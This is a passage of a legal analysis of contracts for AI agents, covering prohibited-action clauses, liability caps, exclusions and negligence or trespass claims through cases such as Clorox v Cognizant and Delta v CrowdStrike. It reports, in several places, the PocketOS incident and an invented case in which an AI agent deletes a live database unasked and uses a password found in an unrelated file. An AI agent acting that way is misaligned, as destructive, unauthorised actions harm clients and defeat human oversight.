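Lawyers have begun to propose terms for contractors that use agents. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts*, written after the PocketOS deletion, recommends a list of prohibited actions, such as deleting data, changing security settings or altering audit logs. It would back the list with "negative testing" before the client accepts the system, in which testers give the agent dangerous commands and check that it won't carry them out unless a person approves. Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* recommends stricter authorisation for actions with greater consequences, so that an agent may read data freely but needs permission to carry out transactions. It would also give the client a right to switch the agent off quickly.

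A list of prohibited actions makes a breach easier to prove. If the contractor promised that no agent would delete live data without written approval, the client only has to show the log entry for the deletion and the absence of an approval. For the listed actions, the contractor has in effect promised a result, not just care in trying to achieve it.

Several proposals would make that log entry easier to obtain. *Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks*, in Today's General Counsel, calls for each agent to have its own credentials and only the permissions its task requires. The agent at PocketOS worked under neither restriction. Separate credentials also help show whether an agent or a person deleted something. Mayer Brown wants the provider to keep readable logs of the agent's decisions and let the client inspect them. Lander & Rogers adds that a named member of the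 client's staff, such as its security chief, should give approval before an agent gets access to another database or tool.

NTT DATA, an IT services company, already imposes some of these terms on its own suppliers through its *General Procurement Terms and Conditions*. A supplier may not use AI in any part of its work, including back-office tasks, without prior written consent. It must disclose the models involved, maintain logging and human oversight, and report any lost data or AI incident within 24 hours of suspecting it. A contractor that secretly ran an agent under these terms would be in breach as soon as the agent started work. If the agent then deleted a database, the client could claim without proving poor supervision.

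It may be unclear whether a promise of skill and care covers the agent's own conduct. Mayer Brown would settle this by expressly extending the promise of workmanlike performance to agents' work, as if people had done it. The contract then needs to define an agent. A definition in Vorys' *Agentic AI Sliding Toward Services on the Contracting Spectrum* covers software that acts "with or without contemporaneous human instruction", which matters in a case like PocketOS, where nobody asked for the deletion.

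Contractors can counter most of these clauses. Sprintlaw advises them to promise skill and care rather than guarantee outcomes, because AI output is probabilistic and depends on the customer's systems and data. It also recommends excluding failures of outside tools unless the contractor's own breach caused them. Refusing to guarantee outcomes is reasonable when an agent drafts text or sorts tickets, but the case is weaker for deletion, since the contractor can withhold permission to delete even if it cannot predict what the agent will do. The exclusion for outside tools is harder to defend when the contractor chose the tool and gave it the password.

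A better objection is that the contractor cannot pass these duties on to its AI provider. NTT DATA requires its suppliers to put equivalent obligations on the companies whose AI they use. Lander & Rogers doubts that smaller developers can make large AI providers accept such terms, so a small contractor may be making promises to its client that its AI provider hasn't made to it.

Lander & Rogers thinks the likely compromise will resemble cybersecurity contracts. A contractor will refuse liability for everything its agent does, but may accept liability for failing to monitor and test the agent or to keep recent backups. This protects the client more than it might seem, because a recent backup that the agent cannot reach prevents most of the damage, whatever made the agent act, and its absence is easy to prove. The client has to check that the contractor is meeting these duties while the contract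 runs, because a right to inspect logs helps little if the client first uses it after data has been deleted.

### Two versions of the promise

Suppose first that the contractor in the invented case promised to keep a copy of the order database no more than 24 hours old, beyond the agent's reach, and to restore service within eight hours. After the deletion, the contractor has no copy, and one failed restoration proves the breach. An "as is" clause elsewhere in the contract does not help the contractor. Had the contractor kept its promise, the client would still have lost eight hours of orders and had to re-enter a day's records. If those losses would have come to $100,000, that amount is subtracted from the client's total loss, leaving a claim of $3.9 million.

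Now suppose the contractor promised only reasonable skill and care and disclaimed liability for losses that backups would have prevented. The client agreed to keep its own backups but kept none. If a backup would have limited the loss to $1 million, the client can claim at most that amount, and it still has to prove carelessness. With the same 60% chance of success as before, the claim is worth $600,000 on average, before legal costs. If the contract also banned deleting live data without the client's written approval, the client could almost certainly prove a breach, and the claim would be worth close to $1 million.

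The agent did the same thing under both contracts, but the client's claim differs by $3.3 million. Both claim amounts assume that neither contract limits what the contractor owes, which would be unusual for a $500,000 service.

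## Liability caps, excluded losses and their exceptions

In the last example, the claims of $3.9 million and $600,000 arose under a contract that did not limit what the contractor owed. Most IT contracts do limit it, with a liability cap, which sets the most one party can owe the other, and a list of excluded losses, which the client cannot claim. Most also contain carve-outs, which are kinds of claim that the cap or the exclusions do not apply to. Under common versions of these terms, a client that conclusively proves a breach recovers only about an eighth of a $4 million loss.

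### From the whole loss to the sum owed

A contract used by the software company Nuance, quoted in Barclay Damon's *Data breach case highlights need to scrutinize IT contracts*, has the usual three parts. One clause keeps Nuance liable for fraud, for intentional or criminal misconduct, and for death, injury or damage to tangible property caused by its negligence. Another excludes lost profits, revenue, savings and customers, loss of use of software or data, and any "special, consequential or indirect loss". A third caps any remaining liability at the amount the customer paid in that year.

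To work out what a client can claim under such a contract, a lawyer sorts the losses by type, removes the excluded types and applies the cap to the rest. The lawyer then checks whether a carve-out lifts the cap, the exclusions or both. The exclusions come before the cap because excluded losses do not count toward it. If a client loses $4 million under a contract with a $500,000 cap, but only $400,000 remains after the exclusions, it recovers $400,000.

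English courts still use *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) to separate direct from consequential loss. Direct loss follows naturally from the breach, while consequential loss depends on the client's particular circumstances, and the contractor owes it only if it knew about them. English judges have traditionally read an exclusion of "indirect or consequential loss" as covering only the second kind, though some have recently doubted that reading. On the traditional view, the profit that any retailer would lose when its order system fails is direct, so the client can claim it despite the exclusion. American courts more often treat lost profit from the client's dealings with its own customers as consequential.

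Contractors avoid arguing over whether a loss is direct or indirect by naming the losses they will not pay for in either case. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Liability 101*, a guide to technology and outsourcing contracts under English law, says the parties often agree to exclude a market-standard list of losses, which covers wasted expenditure and lost profit or revenue, goodwill, opportunity and data. The guide adds that a well-advised customer would refuse to exclude lost data where storing or processing data is central to the service. Data is central to the order system in the invented case, but a client that signs the contractor's form without advice may never notice the exclusion.

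In February 2026 Clifford Chance argued that technology agreements typically exclude liability for the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause. Its examples include lost revenue from disruption, regulatory fines, customers who leave after an error, and a database deleted by a coding agent. The liability cap is also usually based on fees, and the losses can easily be much larger. The article is mainly about companies that supply agents, so it applies to a contractor only if the contractor's terms resemble theirs. It also treats many of these losses as consequential by nature, which oversimplifies English law, where most such losses are excluded because the contract names them. But its main point holds for the invented case, in which lost profit and money owed to customers make up 81% of the loss.

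### How the Court of Appeal read "loss of profit"

The insurer CIS General Insurance hired IBM in 2015 to build and run a new IT system. The project ran late, the insurer refused to pay an invoice of about £2.9 million, and IBM ended the contract over it in 2017. The High Court found that IBM had no right to end it. The insurer claimed about £122 million that it had spent on a system it never received.

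In *CIS General Insurance v IBM* (2022), the contract excluded "loss of profit, revenue, savings". IBM argued that a business spends money on a system in the hope of earning it back, so a claim for the wasted money amounts to a claim for lost profit and savings. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed that part of the judgment because wasted spending falls outside the ordinary meaning of those words. Spending can be added up from invoices, whereas lost profit depends on a guess about what would have happened. The court also required clear words to show that a customer had given up its most obvious remedy against a supplier that had abandoned the contract. The liability cap still applied and reduced the claim to about £80 million.

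A client whose data an agent has deleted can use this reasoning to claim its repair costs. An exclusion of lost profit does not cover the $750,000 it spends on restoring systems and re-creating records, because that is money it has paid out. The decision does not help it recover the $2.25 million of lost profit, which the exclusion does cover. A contractor that wants more protection can add wasted expenditure to its list of excluded losses, as the market-standard list already does.

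### How large the caps are

Common Paper publishes free standard contracts for selling software and can track how its users change them. Its *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) covers 16,140 signed agreements from 2,223 companies, though these include confidentiality agreements, which aren't useful for studying caps. Among the cloud service agreements signed in the year to June 2026, 96% capped liability at one times the fees. A second, higher cap for named risks appeared in 6.9%, up from 4.1% a year earlier, and twice the fees had overtaken five times the fees as the more common size for it. The share of agreements that left some claims unlimited rose from 1.1% to 10.2%, mostly for extreme conduct such as gross negligence, wilful misconduct and fraud.

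These companies all started from the same template and were selling subscriptions, so the figures reflect deals in which few customers negotiated hard. Contractors that run a client's systems sometimes accept higher caps. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that cloud providers are unlikely to go above 12 months' fees, while providers of outsourced business processes typically accept 200% of fees or more. For breaches of data protection and security, caps range from 100% to 500% of fees. The firm bases these ranges on its own experience and gives no count of contracts. They would give the invented contractor, with its $500,000 fee, a general cap of $500,000 to about $1 million and a data cap of up to $2.5 million.

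Negotiators spend more effort on these clauses than they think the clauses deserve. *Most Negotiated Terms 2024* reports a World Commerce & Contracting survey of 937 organisations, about half with annual revenue below $1 billion. Limitation of liability was the most negotiated term but only ninth in importance, and it was not among the ten most disputed terms. World Commerce & Contracting takes this as a sign that negotiators neglect the terms that make contracts succeed, such as scope and delivery. That is fair for everyday disputes about price or lateness, but liability caps matter in rare disasters, which a survey of frequent disputes will tend to miss.

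The way a cap counts fees can matter as much as the multiple it applies to them. A cap based on fees already paid is small at the start of a contract. If the hypothetical contractor bills monthly and its agent deletes the database after two payments, the client has paid $83,333 and, read literally, the cap limits its recovery to that amount. A client should ask for a cap based on the fees payable over a full year, or a fixed sum if that is higher.

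It can also be unclear whether a cap applies once or to each claim. The energy supplier Drax sued the IT company Wipro over a failed software project, with claims about misleading information, quality, delay and cancellation. According to Bird & Bird's *Interesting English judgement on the interpretation of limitation of liability clause*, Drax argued for a separate cap on each claim, which would have allowed about £31 million, while Wipro argued for a single cap of about £11.5 million. The High Court agreed with Wipro in 2023. The same question would arise if an agent damaged a client's systems twice in one year. Suppliers also make mistakes with caps. Aber Law Firm's *Limitation of Liability Clause* describes a software vendor whose own 12-month cap eliminated its claim, a result that a US federal appeals court upheld in August 2025.

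### The four-million-dollar claim under five contracts

Suppose the client in the invented case has proved a breach and the contractor can pay. Of the client's $4 million loss, $400,000 is for restoring systems and $350,000 is for re-creating data. The general cap is one year's fees.

| Terms of the contract | Left after exclusions | Limit | Client recovers | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profit and customer claims excluded | $750,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $3,500,000 |
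| Lost data excluded as well | $400,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $3,600,000 |
| Higher cap for data loss; lost profit and customer claims still excluded | $750,000 | $2,000,000 | $750,000 | $3,250,000 |
| Higher cap for data loss; no exclusions | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Gross negligence carved out and proved | $4,000,000 | None | Up to $4,000,000 | As little as $0 |

The higher cap is four times the general cap of $500,000, but it adds only $250,000 to the client's recovery while the exclusions stand, because only $750,000 of the client's losses can be claimed. Raising the general cap to $1 million would add the same $250,000. Lifting the exclusions under the higher cap adds a further $1.25 million. Clients that concentrate on raising the cap would often gain more by negotiating the exclusions.

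The exclusion of lost data costs $100,000 in the table, on the assumption that it removes only the cost of re-creating records. Some contracts exclude all loss arising from the loss of data, and a contractor would say that this covers everything the deletion caused, including restoration work. A court might resist that reading, as the Court of Appeal did with IBM's clause, because it would leave the client with no remedy for the most serious failure in the contract. It is safer to include what Norton Rose Fulbright calls an assumed losses clause, which lists losses that the client can claim even if an exclusion would otherwise cover them. The list often includes the cost of correcting data that the provider destroyed. A provider that is not responsible for backups may agree only to restore the data to the last available backup, which helps little if the agent has deleted the backups too.

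For the higher cap to apply, its wording must also cover deletion. In Common Paper's standard contract, the higher cap applies by default to confidentiality, to privacy and security, and to promises to cover certain claims. An agent that uses a valid password to erase an order database has disclosed nothing confidential, and a contractor would argue that there was no security breach. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the UK has kept in its own version, defines a personal data breach to include a security failure that leads to the accidental destruction or loss of personal data. If the contract borrows that definition, wiping a database of customers' names and addresses can fall under the higher cap, but wiping product codes and stock levels would not. A clause that names "loss, corruption or deletion of client data, by any cause within the contractor's control" avoids the problem.

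The gross negligence carve-out is worth much less than $4 million because the client has to prove an extreme departure from ordinary care. If the client has a 20% chance of proving this and would otherwise recover the $500,000 cap, its claim is worth $1.2 million on average. That is still more than twice the cap, which is why clients plead gross negligence whenever the facts allow.

These limits also reduce the value of a well-drafted promise. Without them, the firm promise of a recent backup was worth $3.3 million more to the client than the loose promise of reasonable care. If the contract excludes lost profit and customer claims and caps liability at $500,000, the client recovers $500,000 under the backup promise and at most $300,000 on average under the promise of care, so the difference could be as little as $200,000.

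### Clorox v. Cognizant

Clorox's suit against its IT contractor, Cognizant, is a closely watched test of these terms. Cognizant had run Clorox's help desk under the 2013 agreement for ten years when, on 11 August 2023, someone phoned pretending to be a Clorox employee. Clorox alleges that the desk never checked who was calling. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports that staff allegedly reset the caller's passwords for Okta, a login service, and for Clorox's private network. They also allegedly reset the second login check, which relies on a separate device, more than once, and changed the phone number that received its text codes. The hacker then used the same trick to take over an IT security employee's account, which gave much wider access.

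Clorox noticed the intrusion after three hours, but had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand. It also accuses Cognizant of hampering the clean-up by failing to deactivate certain accounts and to restore data properly (Insurance Journal, 2025). Of Clorox's allegations, this is the closest to what clients will claim when a contractor's agent deletes data and its staff cannot restore it.

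Clorox filed the case in the Superior Court of Alameda County, California, on 22 July 2025. TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists its four claims as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. Clorox wants punitive damages in addition to the $380 million. About $49 million of the loss, or 13%, is the cost of repair, compared with 19% in the invented case. Most of the remaining $331 million comes from products that Clorox could not ship. If the contract's waiver of consequential damages applies to those lost sales, it removes most of the claim before the cap is applied.

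Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* explains why Clorox can hope to recover more. The agreement capped damages and waived consequential damages, but made exceptions for gross negligence and obligations relating to data. According to Hunton, the judge dropped the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 but declined to strike out the $380 million. Hunton reports that the judge regarded password resets as critical security functions rather than low-level administration, and found that they could support a claim of gross negligence.

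The court ruled at the pleading stage, so nobody has yet decided whether Cognizant was grossly negligent, whether the carve-outs cover the whole loss or whether Clorox's figures are right. Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no verdict or settlement. Hunton thinks the ruling may matter most in settlement talks, since a defendant facing a possible $380 million will pay more than one facing a capped sum. Hunton also warns that market terms now differ in some ways from those written in 2013.

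Other courts have read exceptions to liability limits more narrowly. Mayer Brown (2013) describes a software developer that stopped providing services to a client. Their contract excluded indirect damages except in cases of wilful acts or gross negligence. The client argued that the exception applied, but the court found that the parties had not meant it to cover a developer that simply stopped work, and enforced the exclusion. A client therefore cannot assume that a deliberate or serious breach counts as a wilful act or gross negligence under the contract.

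When an agent deletes something, the hard part will be showing that people were grossly negligent. The service-desk staff allegedly broke a written procedure themselves, several times in a day, while a single password left in the wrong file will probably look like ordinary carelessness. The client's case is much stronger if the agent had already deleted something that month and the contractor left its access unchanged, or if an engineer switched off a confirmation step to save time.

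### Limits that English courts will not enforce

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 is the client's main protection against liability caps and exclusions in England and Wales. It voids any term excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, but a term limiting liability for damaged systems has to pass a test of reasonableness. The test applies when the contractor breaks a duty to take reasonable care, including a duty in the contract itself, even if the parties negotiated the term. If the contractor dealt on its own standard terms, the test also applies when it breaks a promise of a result. The test may therefore not apply when a heavily negotiated contract promises a result, which can leave the client with less protection against a cap than if the contractor had promised only reasonable care.

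The contractor has to prove that the term was reasonable, given what the parties knew or should have had in mind when they signed. For a cap, the court considers what resources the contractor could expect to have and how far it could have insured itself. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low, which cost it about £1.3 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 while carrying £50 million of insurance, and the court found the cap unreasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), by contrast, the Court of Appeal upheld an exclusion of indirect loss and a cap at the contract price, largely because two experienced companies had negotiated the deal and were the best judges of whether it was fair.

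A small client on a contractor's standard form, facing a $500,000 cap when the contractor has $5 million of insurance cover, can reasonably hope that a court will strike down the cap, as in St Albans. If the client is large and has its own lawyers, the court will probably uphold the cap, as in Watford. The Act's test does not apply when English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, as with an American client and an Indian contractor who have no other link to England.

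Bad drafting can also defeat a cap. Norton Rose Fulbright warns that if a clause tries to limit liability that cannot legally be limited, the whole clause may fail unless the court can remove the offending part. Contracts therefore usually state first that they do not limit those liabilities.

In contracts made after 12 September 2025, a term that one business imposes on another is not binding under Article 13 of the EU Data Act if it limits the imposing business's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. The article covers terms about access to and use of data and about remedies for breaking data-related obligations. A client could plausibly argue that looking after its order database is such an obligation, but the contractor will point out that the Act was written mainly with data sharing in mind.

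### Limits that American courts will not enforce

American courts presume that businesses may divide risk as they choose. Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a seller of goods exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which roughly means grossly one-sided in both its terms and how the parties agreed to them. Under that section, an exclusion of purely commercial loss is acceptable on its face. If an exclusive remedy fails of its essential purpose, as when a seller promises only to repair a product and never manages to, the buyer regains the Code's ordinary remedies. These rules apply to service contracts only by analogy, and a cap of a year's fees does not fail in this way, because the client can still recover money up to that amount.

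California goes further for serious wrongs. Section 1668 of its Civil Code bars contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury to another's person or property, or breaking the law. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (2025), the California Supreme Court considered whether the section also bars contracts that only limit damages. New England Country Foods sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and paid VanLaw to make it. It alleged that VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to the chain directly, and it sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages. The contract excluded lost profits and capped each side's liability at two years of gross revenue.

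A federal trial court had dismissed the case because it read the statute as forbidding only complete exemptions. The California court disagreed on 24 April 2025 and held that a limit on damages for wilful injury is as invalid as a full release. It reasoned that the legislature did not mean to let parties negotiate a price for deliberately harming each other. It made no exception for commercial parties that had bargained over the clause.

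Operators rarely intend for their agents to delete databases, so the court's treatment of gross and ordinary negligence matters more here. The court cited its 2007 decision that an agreement cannot release a party from liability for gross negligence, whatever the context. Businesses have more freedom to limit liability for ordinary negligence. The court discussed an earlier appeal over a contract to study food disinfection equipment, in which the judges upheld an exclusion of lost profits against both the contract and negligence claims.

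The same judgment held that section 1668 does not apply to a breach of contract, even an intentional one, unless the contractor also broke a duty that exists independently of the contract. A contractor that knowingly ignored its promise to keep backups away from the agent could therefore still rely on its cap. To use the statute against the cap, the client must show a separate tort, and American courts often refuse to treat a broken promise as a tort. Clorox's position is easier because its agreement has its own exceptions, so it does not depend on the statute alone.

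A client could also try the part of the section on violations of law, which covers even negligent ones. California requires businesses that hold certain personal information to take reasonable steps against its unauthorised destruction. If a contractor carelessly broke that duty, the client could argue that the cap is invalid to that extent. The argument is untested where an AI agent deleted the data, and it would not cover stock and order data that identifies nobody.

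New York's highest court held in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) that a party cannot use a contract to protect itself from the results of its own gross negligence. The case involved a fire alarm monitoring company that disregarded signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, and the fire spread. The rule applies to clauses that limit damages to a nominal sum as well as to those that exclude liability entirely. The court defined gross negligence narrowly, as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing" or shows reckless indifference to others' rights.

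Whether a cap counts as a "nominal sum" matters to a contractor whose cap is a year's fees. Caps in the alarm business are often a few hundred dollars. A contractor with a $500,000 cap would argue that this is a real sum and that the cap should stand even if the contractor was grossly negligent. The client would reply that the cap is an eighth of the loss. The outcome may depend on how the court compares the cap with the risk the parties could foresee when they signed.

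States differ on whether a liability cap can hold against gross negligence claims, and the choice of governing law can matter more than adding another year's fees to the cap. In *Ironclad or leaky sieve*, Lindquist and Prywes advise companies that want their cap to hold against such claims to choose the law of a state that permits this and has a reasonable connection to the deal. Clients can do the opposite and choose a state that doesn't permit it. Most will find it simpler to write an exception for gross negligence into the contract and define the term there. The definition is even more useful under English law, which has no general concept of gross negligence, so a judge would otherwise have to work out what the parties meant.

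Suppose a contract has a $500,000 cap with no exceptions, and the contractor kept running an agent it knew had already deleted live data. Under California law, the client would have a good chance of escaping the cap if it could prove a tort independent of the contract. Under New York law, the client would have to prove recklessness and show that $500,000 is a nominal sum. An English court would ask only whether the cap was reasonable when the parties signed, so the contractor's later recklessness would not defeat an otherwise reasonable cap.

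## Negligence and other claims outside the contract

A client that can recover only $500,000 of a $4 million loss under its contract has a strong reason to look for a claim outside it. An ordinary negligence claim seldom avoids the cap, because most IT contracts apply the cap to every claim connected with the services, "whether in contract, tort or otherwise". A gross negligence claim may avoid it in New York and California, and some contracts exempt gross negligence from the cap themselves, as Clorox's agreement with Cognizant did. An American tort claim can also bring punitive damages, which courts do not normally award for breach of contract.

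Contractors argue that the two businesses divided the risk when they signed the contract, and that a client should not get a better deal by presenting a breach of contract as another kind of claim. American courts often accept this argument, and English courts reach a similar result through different reasoning.

### What a negligence claim needs

The client has to prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and damage of a kind that tort law compensates. In the invented case, the breach might be an engineer's decision to give the agent one login for both the live order database and its backups. To test causation, a court asks what would have happened without the mistake. If the agent's login had reached only the database, the agent would still have deleted it, but the backups would have survived and the client would have avoided most of the loss.

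The client only has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the agent's exact steps, and lost data is a foreseeable result of giving an agent power to delete it. The hardest part is the type of loss. If a technician drops a client's server and breaks it, the client can sue in negligence because the damage is physical. The agent broke nothing physical, and the whole $4 million is money spent, earnings missed or debts to customers.

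### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, American courts normally leave purely financial loss between contracting parties to contract law. The rule protects the parties' bargain, since a liability cap or exclusion would mean little if the client could sue in tort for the same failure. The California Supreme Court has also said that the rule keeps contract and tort law separate, and that it applies with particular force when commercial activities go wrong through carelessness or accident, which is how most deletions by agents happen.

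Exceptions to the economic loss rule vary by state. The rule does not bar claims for injury to a person, damage to other property, or breach of a duty independent of the contract, such as the duty not to commit fraud. Some states also let clients sue certain professionals, such as lawyers and auditors, for careless work despite having a contract with them.

A client that has lost its database will therefore argue that the data was its property and that the agent damaged it. The courts have not settled this. In *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected a pharmacy's negligence claim over a computer system that had lost its data, and treated the loss as commercial. But in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that an insurance agent who lost access to his electronic records when the company took back its computer could sue over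 them as he could over paper ones. His claim, however, was for conversion, which means taking or keeping another person's property and requires an intentional act. A judge could accept that someone can wrongfully take data and still hold that carelessly deleting it causes only financial loss.

Even if data is property, the contractor can also argue that the client hired it to look after the database, so losing the database is a failure to perform the contract. The argument is strong if the contractor runs the client's order system and the agent damages that system's database. It is weaker if the agent had a narrow job, such as updating a website, and damaged an accounting database that the contract did not cover.

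### Assumption of responsibility in England

English courts start from a similar distinction. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor's excavator cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 for four more melts that the power cut prevented, because that loss did not result from damage to the factory's own property.

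An English client would have trouble getting damage to its database treated as recoverable property damage. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it over until the publisher had paid. The Court of Appeal held that the firm could not keep the database as security, because nobody can possess something intangible. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 now allows courts to recognise property that is neither a physical object nor a legal right, but Parliament passed it mainly with assets such as crypto-tokens in mind and left judges to decide whether ordinary business files qualify.

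The client's better route is to argue that the contractor assumed responsibility. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a party that takes on a task for someone who it knows will rely on its skill can owe them a duty to protect them from financial loss. *Henderson v Merrett* (1995) confirmed that this duty can exist alongside a contract. In *Robinson v P E Jones* (2011), however, the Court of Appeal held that a house builder had not assumed any responsibility in tort for defects beyond what it promised in the contract, and contrasted builders with professionals who give advice.

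An IT contractor falls somewhere between the builder and the adviser. It acts much like a professional adviser when it designs a client's backup arrangements and recommends how to use agents, and more like the builder when it follows a technical specification. Even a client that establishes a duty of care may gain little, because English judges read the duty together with the contract, so a reasonable cap that mentions negligence will usually limit the tort claim too. The main benefit may be more time to sue. The client normally has six years for either claim, but the period runs from the breach in contract and from the damage in tort, which helps if the contractor set up the faulty access years before the agent used it.

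### Aegis v. UKG: a payroll system goes down

A California case shows how completely the economic loss rule can defeat a client. Aegis runs assisted-living homes in three states and used timekeeping and payroll software from Kronos, a subsidiary of UKG. In December 2021 criminals attacked the cloud service that hosted the software, and Aegis could not use the software for almost six weeks. Aegis did not pay its staff correctly, and they filed two class actions against it.

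The contract gave Aegis very little recourse. Service credits were the only remedy for an outage, each side had given up claims for consequential loss, and the services were "not guaranteed to be error-free or uninterrupted". Aegis instead sued in tort, alleging gross negligence and two kinds of misrepresentation, and added a claim under California's unfair competition statute.

In *Aegis Senior Communities LLC v. UKG Inc*, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all of these claims on 4 September 2024. She held that the economic loss rule applies equally to gross negligence, because in California gross negligence is ordinary negligence with extreme conduct added. The complaint said that the contract "gave rise to a duty of care", which made it easy for her to find that the claim was not independent of the contract. The parties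 had foreseen outages and agreed on a remedy for them.

Aegis argued that the exception for professional services applied. The California Supreme Court has said the exception exists because most clients cannot inspect a professional's work and so cannot protect themselves. The judge rejected the argument because Aegis had bought software as a service, which she said did not resemble the work of physicians, lawyers or auditors. She also refused to measure UKG against security guidance from bodies such as the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because the contract included none of it. Aegis had not bargained for those standards even when it signed with UKG again in October 2022, after the attack.

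The misrepresentation claims failed partly because the contract replaced all earlier statements between the parties, so Aegis could not rely on UKG's marketing. A claim based on a contractor's website promise that its agents never touch live data could fail for the same reason.

This is only one trial judge's ruling, and a contractor with agents in a client's systems is easier to sue than UKG was. The contractor sells skilled work instead of access to software, and a client can seldom inspect what the agent is doing, which is the reason California gives for its professional exception. The contractor in the invented case also ran the software that did the damage, whereas criminals attacked UKG. But a client that sues over lost service and bases the contractor's duty on the contract will probably lose, as Aegis did.

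### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The airline Delta got further than Aegis with a much larger claim. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside customers' Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that crashed more than eight million machines worldwide. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), a Reuters report, says Delta put its lost revenue and added expenses at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million.

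On 25 October 2024, Delta Air Lines (2024) sued in the Superior Court of Fulton County, Georgia. The complaint listed computer trespass and trespass to personalty (interference with movable property) before breach of contract, then fraud, product defect, gross negligence and deceptive business practices. Delta also asked for punitive damages. The order of the claims makes sense because the two companies' June 2022 contract capped each side's liability and excluded consequential damages.

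CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Georgia's economic loss rule "specifically precludes Delta's efforts" to claim these losses in tort (quoted by NBC Philadelphia). On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to proceed. On gross negligence, she relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. She also cited a public statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

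Delta alleged trespass, arguing that CrowdStrike had no permission to install this update because Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates. CrowdStrike argues that the 2022 agreement authorised it to enter and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. The judge held that Delta had sufficiently alleged knowing, unauthorised access.

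Reports differ on how much of the case CrowdStrike defeated. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) describes the fraud claims as gone. Reuters reports more precisely that the judge rejected claims about statements made before the June 2022 contract but kept a narrower one, that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. Delta had already withdrawn its claims about product defects and deceptive practices.

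The economic loss rule could still defeat Delta's claims. Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the rule and wrote that one of them would "eviscerate" it. She also wrote that two successful, sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule. Georgia, like California, makes an exception for duties that exist apart from the contract, and the duty not to enter a computer without permission fits that exception much better than a duty to provide good service does. The exception is the most likely reason the trespass claim survived despite her criticism of Delta's arguments. It is a weaker explanation for why the gross negligence claim survived, because that claim is more closely tied to the contract.

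CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, predicts in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) that the court will either reject Delta's remaining claims or cap them by contract "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta seeks. The May 2025 ruling is weaker evidence that the cap will hold than Transportation Today suggests. The passages it quotes concern the economic loss rule, and the court ruled before any evidence was presented, when Georgia judges may dismiss a case only if they are certain that the claimant could not win. If Delta proves gross negligence, it will argue that CrowdStrike cannot use the contract to limit its liability.

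The court had decided none of this by mid-2026. In its report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the parties were still in discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. That report and the annual figures in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* together put its legal, professional and other expenses from the outage at about $196 million after insurance. The total also covers shareholder suits and government inquiries, but it is more than twenty times the largest sum CrowdStrike expects to owe Delta. A contractor with a sound liability cap can therefore still spend a great deal of money proving that the cap holds.

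### When an agent's access becomes trespass

Clients turn to computer trespass claims partly to avoid the economic loss rule and partly to recover lost profits, which Georgia's statute allows but most IT contracts exclude. In California, data owners can sue anyone who knowingly accesses their data and deletes it without permission. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some civil suits over unauthorised access, but not over negligent software design. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates crimes but gives victims no civil claim.

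A contractor usually has permission to be in the client's systems, so the dispute is about how far that permission went. If the contract lets the contractor's staff into the live database but bans AI agents from it without written consent, a contractor that runs an agent there without that consent has exceeded its permission, and the client can plead trespass much as Delta did. If the contract gives the contractor general administrator access and has no terms about agents, the claim is weak.

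Under Georgia's statute, the client also has to prove knowledge that the use was unauthorised and an intention to delete data or interfere with its use. The law does not attribute knowledge to software, so the client has to show that a person had it. An agent that comes across a password in an unrelated file and uses it, as at PocketOS, may have entered a system that nobody at the firm meant it to enter. In that case the contractor has been careless, perhaps grossly so, but probably has not committed computer trespass. The client has a stronger case if an engineer saw in the logs that the agent was using passwords it had found and let it continue.

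Delta's claim has the same weak point. CrowdStrike meant to send the update but not to crash Delta's computers, so Delta will have to show that intending to send the update is enough under the statute.

### What counts as carelessness with an agent

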